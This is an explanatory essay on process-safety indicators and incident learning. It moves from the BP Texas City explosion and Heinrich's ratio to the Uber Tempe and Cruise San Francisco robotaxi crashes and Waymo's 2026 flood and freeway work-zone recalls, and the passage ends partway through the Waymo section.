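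| 4 October 1998 | The stack caught fire in a storm. | Staff put the fire out. Amoco did not investigate. |
| 16 January 1999 | Liquid drained into the drum overflowed into the sewer and gave off a vapour cloud. The drum's alarm failed. | Operators dispersed the cloud with water. BP filed no report. |
| 23 July 2000 | The stack caught fire and burned through five 12-hour shifts. | Staff shut down the leaking equipment. BP did not investigate. |
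| 25 March 2004 | A power cut caused relief valves to open, and a vapour cloud formed. | BP recorded an environmental event and did not review the drum's safety. |

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives inconsistent totals, from none to three, for how many of these the company investigated. Its detailed histories support three, if one includes the 1995 environmental inquiry. That inquiry did not mention the 1994 safety report, which had called for a review of the same drum.

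According to the emissions calculation for the 2004 release, emissions would have been below 150 pounds if the unit had been connected to a flare, which burns waste gas under controlled conditions. The release contained 4,015 pounds of hexane alone. A flare system with a vessel large enough to catch liquid would also have removed much of the danger in 2005, and company policy already required one whenever the refinery made a major modification. Amoco nevertheless replaced the corroded drum with a similar one in 1997. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it big enough for this one too. The refinery manager decided against it, which allowed a smaller pipe and saved $150,000.

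In August 2004, the drum on another unit overfilled and liquid poured out of its stack. Investigators blamed an operator and a faulty alarm switch, and did not discuss the drum's size or open stack. Each repair or reprimand addressed how material had reached a drum but left the open stack in place, so material that reached a drum another way could still escape.

### Why the injury rate looked good

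In 2004 the Texas City refinery had the lowest recordable injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for US refineries, although three workers died there that year. The standard US injury rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted each death as one injury. Leaks and spills from equipment, known as losses of containment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

This number was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. Managers had previously earned credit for completing process safety actions on time, but BP dropped that credit in 2003, and the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

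People at the site could see the danger. A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". BP's executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

At the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's request, BP commissioned an outside review chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes the review's central finding, that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence about process safety. In its opening statement, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) adds that a long period without a process accident may breed complacency: "People can forget to be afraid."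 The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high, so a low rate at a refinery made an inspection less likely.

### Indicators for process safety

Process safety specialists also distinguish leading from lagging indicators, but divide them differently from Perren and colleagues. In process safety, leading indicators record whether people are doing the work that prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment by the due date. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counts near misses as lagging indicators because a safeguard has already failed.

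The industry's answer, published by the American Petroleum Institute in 2010, was a standard called RP 754. It arranges indicators in four tiers by severity:

- Tier 1 covers the most serious releases, such as one that kills somebody.
- Tier 2 covers lesser releases, such as a small leak that burns a worker who needs medical treatment but misses no shifts.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a tower's liquid level passing its safe limit.
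- Tier 4 covers how well the site runs its safety work, such as the share of critical instruments that technicians test on time.

Texas City had warnings at every level. However, a Tier 3 indicator depends on the limits a company has set, and BP had never set an upper limit for the liquid in that tower, so nobody would have counted the most useful warning. BP did have software that could alert managers when a unit went outside its limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting function.

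The first two tiers are suitable for national public reporting and the other two are for internal use, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). The agency had originally asked for public reporting of both leading and lagging indicators. Outsiders can therefore compare companies' releases, but must usually take the companies' word about overdue inspections. One argument for keeping the other two tiers internal is that sites run different processes and set different limits, so publishing how often a limit was exceeded would reward companies for setting loose ones.

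### Heinrich's ratio

The habit of judging the risk of disaster by injuries is decades old. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion. Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by workers. In 2001 Texas City's managers blamed such acts for 90% of injuries at their site, and called for more workers to join a programme for observing colleagues' behaviour.

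Heinrich's original files have not survived, so nobody can check his count. Frank Bird's much larger survey of 1969 produced different proportions, partly because he defined the categories differently. Injury and death rates don't reliably move together. In US private industry the recordable injury rate fell by about two thirds between the early 1990s and 2019, but the rate of fatal injuries at work fell by only about a third. Under-reporting of minor injuries may explain some of that gap, which is another reason not to rely on counts of them.

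For rare disasters the problem is that a total mixes different hazards. The expected number of severe accidents is

$$E = \sum_h n_h s_h$$

where $n_h$ is the number of minor events from hazard $h$ and $s_h$ is the average number of severe accidents for each of them. The overall ratio stays fixed only if $s_h$ is the same for every hazard or the mix of hazards never changes.

A hypothetical refinery has 290 trips and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being severe, and 10 vapour releases, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of severe accidents is 0.129 a year. If a safety campaign halves the trips and cuts while neglected maintenance raises releases to 15, the total number of minor events falls by 47%, but the expected number of severe accidents rises by 28%.

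We can still learn about large events from small ones that share a mechanism. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Major Hazard, Fatal and Non-Fatal Accidents Through Outcomes and Causes* (2015), Linda Bellamy used Dutch accident data to show that the ratio of minor to major accidents differs by hazard, and that minor accidents help to prevent major ones only within the same hazard category.

Near misses are more useful for finding out how a disaster could happen than for estimating its probability. Six of the eight incidents at Texas City produced vapour clouds near the ground, and none ignited. Six clouds are too few to rule out a high chance of ignition. If each had had a 39% chance of igniting, a run of six without a fire would still happen about one time in twenty. But the incidents did show which defences were failing, and engineers could have acted on that without knowing the probability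 of a disaster. The drum's high-level alarm failed in 1999 and again in 2005, and a tower overfilled in 1994 while a faulty gauge misled the operators.

### Kletz on organisational memory

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued in *Lessons From Disaster* (1993) that organisations have no memory because only people remember, and people move on after some years. Their successors find an awkward procedure or an expensive valve, can't see what it is for, and remove it, so eventually the accident happens again. He thought accidents occur more "because we do not use available knowledge" than because we lack it.

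He recommends that every instruction and standard carry a note of the reason for it, with an account of an accident it would have prevented. He also recommends that staff discuss old accidents as well as recent ones, that control rooms keep a folder of accident reports, and that companies check from time to time that people still follow past recommendations. He says nobody should remove equipment or abandon a procedure before finding out why it is there.

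Consultants who surveyed the Texas City refinery shortly before the explosion said they had never seen so many changes of leadership and structure in so short a time. A routine check on old recommendations would have found the unfinished actions from 1994.

But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In 2000 BP had three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. The process safety manager at Texas City helped to write an article about the lessons, published in 2004, which said that ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to process safety and that companies need separate indicators. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many other managers, including executives, had little awareness of these lessons. Kletz's remedies need to reach people who can approve spending, so his folder in the control room would not have helped much, because operators could not authorise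 a flare.

### Whether the lessons held

In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, a distillation tower overfilled during a start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A newly installed level gauge had failed and the outlet valve was closed. This unit did have a flare, but liquid filled the vessel that protects it, entered the fuel gas system and caused flames to shoot out of two furnace fireboxes. BP promised to eliminate open stacks for flammable materials at all its US refineries. The Whiting incident showed that removing these stacks would reduce the danger from an overfilled tower but not the chance of overfilling one.

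On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. When oil and gas reached the rig, the crew directed the flow into a separator that could not handle it, and gas spread across the deck. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety performance.

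BP had changed its refineries after 2005, adding directors with process safety duties and tracking leaks and overdue inspections. But the Baker review covered only refineries, and RP 754 was written for refining and petrochemical plants. The lesson about injury rates applied equally to drilling rigs, but BP had not done enough to apply it there.

By March 2025, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board was satisfied with the responses to 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations. In the remaining one, it asked OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts. The responses show that the recipients acted, but they are little evidence that the hazards shrank. In 2022, naphtha overfilled a vessel at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and the resulting fire killed two workers. In its report on that fire, the board was still urging companies to prevent "recurring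 failures, such as overflow of process vessels".

The rule on trailers appears to have been more successful. A new industry standard banned lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had already moved its contractors' trailers off the site, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant ones during major maintenance. Nobody died when that refinery exploded in 2018. One explosion is limited evidence, and luck played a part. Still, keeping people away from a possible blast protects them whatever causes it, whereas preventing an overfilled vessel requires somebody to get the instruments right every time.

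### What transfers to self-driving fleets

The most common minor crashes in a robotaxi fleet may be like the trips and cuts at a refinery. If another driver rolls into a stationary robotaxi at walking pace, the company can learn something about where the car stops and how predictably it brakes, but very little about whether the software will recognise a person lying in the road. An update could halve the number of minor crashes and leave the risk of a fatal crash unchanged, or increase it. A company that cites a falling rate of minor crashes as evidence that severe ones are becoming less likely needs to show that the two have a common cause.

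It would be more useful to count events tied to particular hazards. The equivalent of Tier 3 might be how often a car brakes hard at the last moment for a pedestrian its sensors could have detected seconds earlier. For Tier 4, a company could count safety tests that engineers skipped before a release, or overdue actions from past incidents. US crash reporting starts at physical contact, so the public would see neither count, much as with refineries. If a company tied bonuses to any of these numbers, people might improve the number and neglect whatever it leaves out, a risk that BP also ran.

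Software makes one of Kletz's remedies easy to apply. Engineers can attach the original incident to each regression test, so that a successor who wants to delete the test can see why it exists. Fleet operators can also search old logs for a hazard that nobody had thought of when the cars recorded the data. Managers at Texas City could have done the same, because the control system had stored five years of start-ups in which the level ran off the top of the gauge, but they had not reviewed them.

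## Self-driving collisions in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Uber's self-driving division also had years of stored data before one of its test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the employees behind the wheel routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to explain why the software could not handle the woman, who was also crossing outside a crosswalk.

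### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. At 9:58 p.m. the car was traveling at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still use their speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it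 never classified the woman in Tempe as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
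| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer round it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room left to steer round |

Whenever the software kept the same classification long enough to build up a short history, it predicted that the pedestrian would move along the lane, when she was in fact walking across it. It made this prediction because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along the lane.

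The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second without alerting the driver. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car was designed to brake hard. If not, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

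Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the system had such a low limit on how fast braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within the system's limits from the start of the emergency would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the estimated impact speed is a little over 20 mph.

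The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with the factory system working. The simulated car slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scene on a test track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and that car also either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

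The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet and that her phone was in her purse, but the tablet's log and the streaming company's records were inconsistent with her account.

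The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the cabin cameras, although their occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones in less than a year. Decades of research on automation had also shown that people monitor a system less well the more reliably it works. The braking delay, the disabled factory automatic braking and the removal of the second employee were each defensible if the driver was watching the road. Because all three decisions depended on her attention, the safeguards failed together when it lapsed.

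### What Uber changed

Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its software driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were hits from behind. Passing pedestrians vandalised two stationary test cars. Another test car hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane, and in the last case the driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked one.

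Nobody would have predicted a death like the one in Tempe from counting these crashes. If some of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking, they would have seemed to support the one-second delay. The useful evidence was in ordinary drives, where cars repeatedly met people crossing in the middle of a block. Uber knew about this hazard and trained its drivers with motorised dummies that crossed mid-block, but its software did not include crossing there among a pedestrian's possible goals.

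Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross at any point along the road. Uber had removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second employee back in each car, installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department.

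Keeping an object's earlier positions is the fix most likely to prevent other kinds of crashes, because it helps with anything that is hard for the software to classify, such as a wheelchair or a person carrying a ladder. The city of Tempe made a much narrower fix. A decorative brick path on the central reservation had looked like a place to cross, so the city replaced it with rocks.

At the NTSB's prompting, Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018. The simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. Because the new software classified her correctly, the replay could not show what would happen if the classification kept changing, as it had in the crash. To test the repair for that problem, Uber would have had to deliberately corrupt the classification and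 see whether the car still braked.

Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it was now testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe car had been allowed to drive at up to 45 mph. Slower cars need to brake hard less often, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform without the delay in the conditions that had led Uber to add it.

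### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) then filed Exponent's partly redacted analysis with California's utilities commission as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

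The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light. The woman was in the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She had already crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Cruise's software was tracking her and the Nissan correctly and checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later.

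She landed there 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to brake by that moment to avoid hitting her. It began braking about half a second later and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

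The lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a valid place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

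Misclassification of the person was central in Tempe but made no difference in San Francisco, because Cruise's collision software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person. The software had no similarly cautious default for the location of the impact.

In San Francisco, the woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but never tracked them. As her body resisted the car's movement, one wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a mechanical fault and stopped the car. In Tempe, the Volvo's standard sensors had registered jolts from the woman under the car 1.7 seconds after the impact. The car's systems treated the jolts as a possible departure from the road and tightened the driver's seat belt. Neither car's software could recognize these signals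 as evidence that something was underneath.

### What Cruise left out

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

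Cruise's executives were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed their car and did not mention the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman, and they did not correct the public account once they had the full recording. In meetings with regulators, they planned to play the full 45-second video instead of describing what happened. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed.

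NHTSA received the full video the same day. But the Standing General Order also required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash, and Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the first report to mention it came on 3 November. The written account matters even when the regulator has the video, because an agency that receives thousands of reports needs a way to decide which videos to watch closely.

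California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It said that it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise, but did not find that the company had set out to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but their clients were Cruise and GM, and they did not interview the regulators. Fortune (2024) reported that they could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team had seen. Notes from an earlier internal interview describe one remote operator seeing the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of that operator and another only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

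Exponent's independence is also questionable. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, described the firm as known for working with defendants. Exponent's view that a human driver would probably have hit the woman helps Cruise, its client, and so deserves some caution. Its other main finding was that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on, which does not help Cruise.

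### The recall, the penalties and the closure

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a three-week review in which engineers searched old driving data and simulated similar situations. They estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. As evidence that the repair worked, Cruise stated that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October.

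A replay of one event is a minimum requirement for a repair, and road data could not have added much for years. If serious events happen at random, on average once every $r$ miles, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is

$$P(0) = e^{-m/r}$$

Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles when the crash happened. Even if the update had done nothing, the fleet would have had a 61% chance of driving another 5 million miles without a repeat at the higher estimated rate of one event per 10 million miles, and a 95% chance at the lower rate of one per 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one per 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without an event. To show that it had fallen below one per 100 million, Cruise would have needed about 300 million.

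The realistic alternative was to simulate many variations, with people lying at different angles, cyclists tangled in their bicycles, and impacts at each corner of the car. Cruise had run simulations to estimate how often the flaw might recur, but the recall report includes no results from testing the repaired software on such variations.

The recall also addressed only some of the causes. It covered the collision software, and its one example of the flaw was a person lying low in the car's path. The recall report does not mention the map error or the software's failure to anticipate that the Nissan might throw someone into the Cruise car's lane, which Exponent counted as a contributing factor. NHTSA separately investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians in the road. That investigation drew on two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks,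 and those problems began before any impact.

As a result, Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 over the omitted details and faced a possible fine of $1.5 million.

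In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. It had reviewed its other crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details. NHTSA also required it to submit mileage by zip code, significant software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days for two years. The agency could have used this information to compare the fleet's behaviour before and after an update, but GM shut Cruise down before the fleet had driven enough miles to test the repair.

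### Stopping in place or pulling over

Both cars had to act on an object that their software could not identify or locate. The Tempe car faced this problem before the impact, and Uber had designed its system to wait. In San Francisco, the harder decision was what the car should do after the impact. NHTSA's 2017 guidance for automated vehicles listed behaviour after a crash among twelve safety elements, but the guidance was voluntary and gave little detail on how to achieve any of them.

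A car that stays in a traffic lane after a collision can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, so there are good reasons for it to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a 2024 recall warned that unexpected braking could lead a vehicle following closely behind to hit the car. That recall concerned moving traffic, but a driver who comes round a bend and finds a stopped robotaxi faces a similar risk.

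Pulling over after a collision can drag a person who is under the car or caught on it. Stopping in place may leave the car resting on that person, but it avoids the further injuries from dragging, and rescuers can lift the car.

The choice depends on two probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that someone is under or caught on the car, and $D$ the harm from moving if so. Let $q$ be the chance that another vehicle hits the car if it stays, and $S$ the harm from that crash. Moving is the safer choice only if

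$$pD < qS$$

Suppose that the two harms are equal and that the chance of a second crash on a slow city street is 1 in 10,000. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is lower than 1 in 10,000. When a car has just hit something its software can't locate, the available data will rarely support an estimate that low. On an unlit motorway, where the chance of a second crash might be 1 in 50, moving a short distance would be much easier to justify, so a single rule for all roads will be wrong on some of them.

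Cruise's software classified collisions by type of object, place of impact and severity. By Exponent's account, though, it turned a poor estimate of the woman's position into a definite "side impact" label, which led to the manoeuvre. A more cautious rule would keep the car still unless the software could rule out a frontal impact.

The car could also stop first and collect more evidence. A remote assistant could look through the cameras, and the software could check for unusual resistance at the wheels as soon as the car tried to move. This would have had a good chance of working in San Francisco, where the woman's legs were visible from the side, but Cruise's car paused too briefly for anyone to intervene. The approach would work less well if the person was completely hidden or the connection failed, and the car would still need a rule for places where it can't safely wait.

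### Other robotaxis that kept moving

Cruise's recall did not require any other company to check what its cars did after a collision. Bauranov, who wants NHTSA to be able to order such checks across the industry, describes a similar failure at Waymo in Issues in Science and Technology. About eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, and the barrier caught on the car. The car tried to pull over instead of stopping, and pushed the barrier along and scraped five parked vehicles.

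Cruise's recall describes a hazard involving a person lying in the road, which would not obviously cover this case, where the object was a barrier. Defining the hazard as a car that drives on with something caught on it would cover this case. The two companies' software may have failed for different reasons, but the same test, using objects of various shapes snagged on a moving car, could have exposed both problems.

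Bauranov also writes that NHTSA's crash database shows robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years since the Cruise crash. This evidence is weaker because he gives no count and does not identify the individual reports, so readers can't tell how often it happened or whether the movement did any harm. The cars could have rolled a few feet while braking, failed to detect a light impact, or detected the impact and pulled over in response. Only the last resembles what Cruise's car did, and each would need a different fix.

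The public crash files can only partly settle the matter, because a search of them would probably miss some cases. Some narratives are blacked out, including Tesla's, as Bauranov notes. Others may be incomplete, as Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco collision were when they left out the dragging.

### Who held the evidence and who could use it

Uber and Cruise each held most of the data about their own crash. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data, and investigators checked the car's speed and movements against separate recordings from Volvo's modules. They also had the police's copies of the streaming records and their own observations of the street at night. Cruise's crash had no comparable public investigation. The NTSB's list *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, omits it but includes the Tempe crash, a 2017 shuttle crash in Las Vegas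 and two open investigations of Waymo.

Exponent had access to Cruise's logs and engineers, and its account of the impact is about as detailed as the NTSB's account of Tempe. But much of its description of how the software detects a collision and chooses a response is blacked out to protect confidential business information. Engineers at another company can read the NTSB's report and check whether their own software discards an object's history when its class changes. They can learn from Exponent's report that Cruise's software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, but too much is blacked out for them to tell how closely their own software's rules resemble Cruise's.

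Regulators changed more slowly than Uber. The NTSB found that by November 2019, twenty months after the crash, Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process for automated test vehicles. It recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate companies' safety assessments and to make submitting them mandatory rather than voluntary.

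## Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and freeway work zones in 2026

Cruise closed before its cars had driven far enough to test their repair. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs more than four times as many cars as Cruise did. In 2026 they encountered deep water on fast roads and closed lanes on freeways often enough to test Waymo's repairs within months. In both cases Waymo first kept its cars away from these hazards and changed the software later.

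### How Waymo turns road events into software

Most public information about how Waymo learns from incidents comes from the company itself. Waymo (2020) described a Field Safety Program that collects, assesses and resolves concerns from real driving, including those raised by employees. Software also searches the fleet's recordings. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of outside notes by kvynlim, describes a program called the Critic that flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better ways to handle those scenes and uses them to train the driving software.

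Engineers then replay and vary the scene in simulation, as with the chain across the driveway. For a closed freeway lane, they might move the cones further apart or add a slow lorry ahead. The Critic checks whether the new behaviour is better. But because the same program finds problems and checks repairs, a Critic that can't recognise a closed lane will miss both the original mistake and a failed repair. Waymo will then depend on riders, police officers and bystanders to report the problem.

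According to slides from Waymo (2021), staff from across the company compare the software's performance with targets for each test method before a release. They make a recommendation to the Safety Board, which gives final approval. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for judging whether software is ready, on the grounds that no single measure can establish that a car is safe. After approval, Waymo releases the update in stages and continues monitoring on the road.

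After an incident, Waymo's Field Safety Committee usually makes the first decisions. It reviews events and can restrict where the cars drive, sometimes within a day. According to a Waymo job advertisement, the person who leads the committee's meetings makes recommendations to the company's senior leaders, including its chief executives. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Waymo can therefore limit a danger before anyone has found its cause or determined whether it is legally a safety defect.

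### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. By the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but the car kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* adds that the water swept the car into a creek.

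The car had detected the water, so better flood detection alone would probably not have saved it. The defect was that on faster roads the software might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo did not explain why. A sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, and most standing water is shallow, so stopping for every puddle would also have had drawbacks.

Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Four days later the Safety Board decided to recall the whole driverless fleet of 3,791 vehicles. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the restrictions were an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

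The letter also calls for eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly count how many vehicles have been repaired, which is useful when owners have to take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns every car and applied the restrictions to all of them in a day, so the count quickly reached 100% and did not show whether the restrictions worked.

A month later, Waymo's flood measures failed in Atlanta. More than two inches of rain fell during the rush hour on 20 May, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the measures were in place, but that the flooding came before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company also uses other weather data, but evidently none of it kept the car off that street. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about a flood from a burst water main, which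 no weather forecast would predict.

An AJC videographer was in another Waymo that evening. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times, AJC reported, first when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park. The recall's description of the defect covered only faster roads, so it did not include that car park.

By 21 May Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio's service had been suspended since April. Rides there resumed in September. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo had made its alerts react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. These changes may be the final remedy, although the article does not link them to the recall filing and wrongly places the recall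 after the Atlanta storm. Given the April incident, the change to the car's route matters more than the change to detection.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. It stopped Bay Area rides before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 23 November 2026).

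It is unclear from these reports whether the September software failed. A car that stops at the edge of a flood may block a junction, but it has not shown the defect described in the recall. The disabled car seems more likely to have driven into the water. The depth of the water and the cars' speeds would help settle the question, but nobody has published them.

### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

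Before the San Antonio car flooded, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about these events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. The filing does not specify where the restriction applied, but Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* says it applied in Phoenix.

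On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) gives a rider's account of a similar trip on Highway 101 that month. His car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", and police followed it.

The committee met on 19 May and halted freeway driving. Waymo told SFist (2026) that it was working to put "recent technical learnings" into its software, but did not mention the seven cars. The Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

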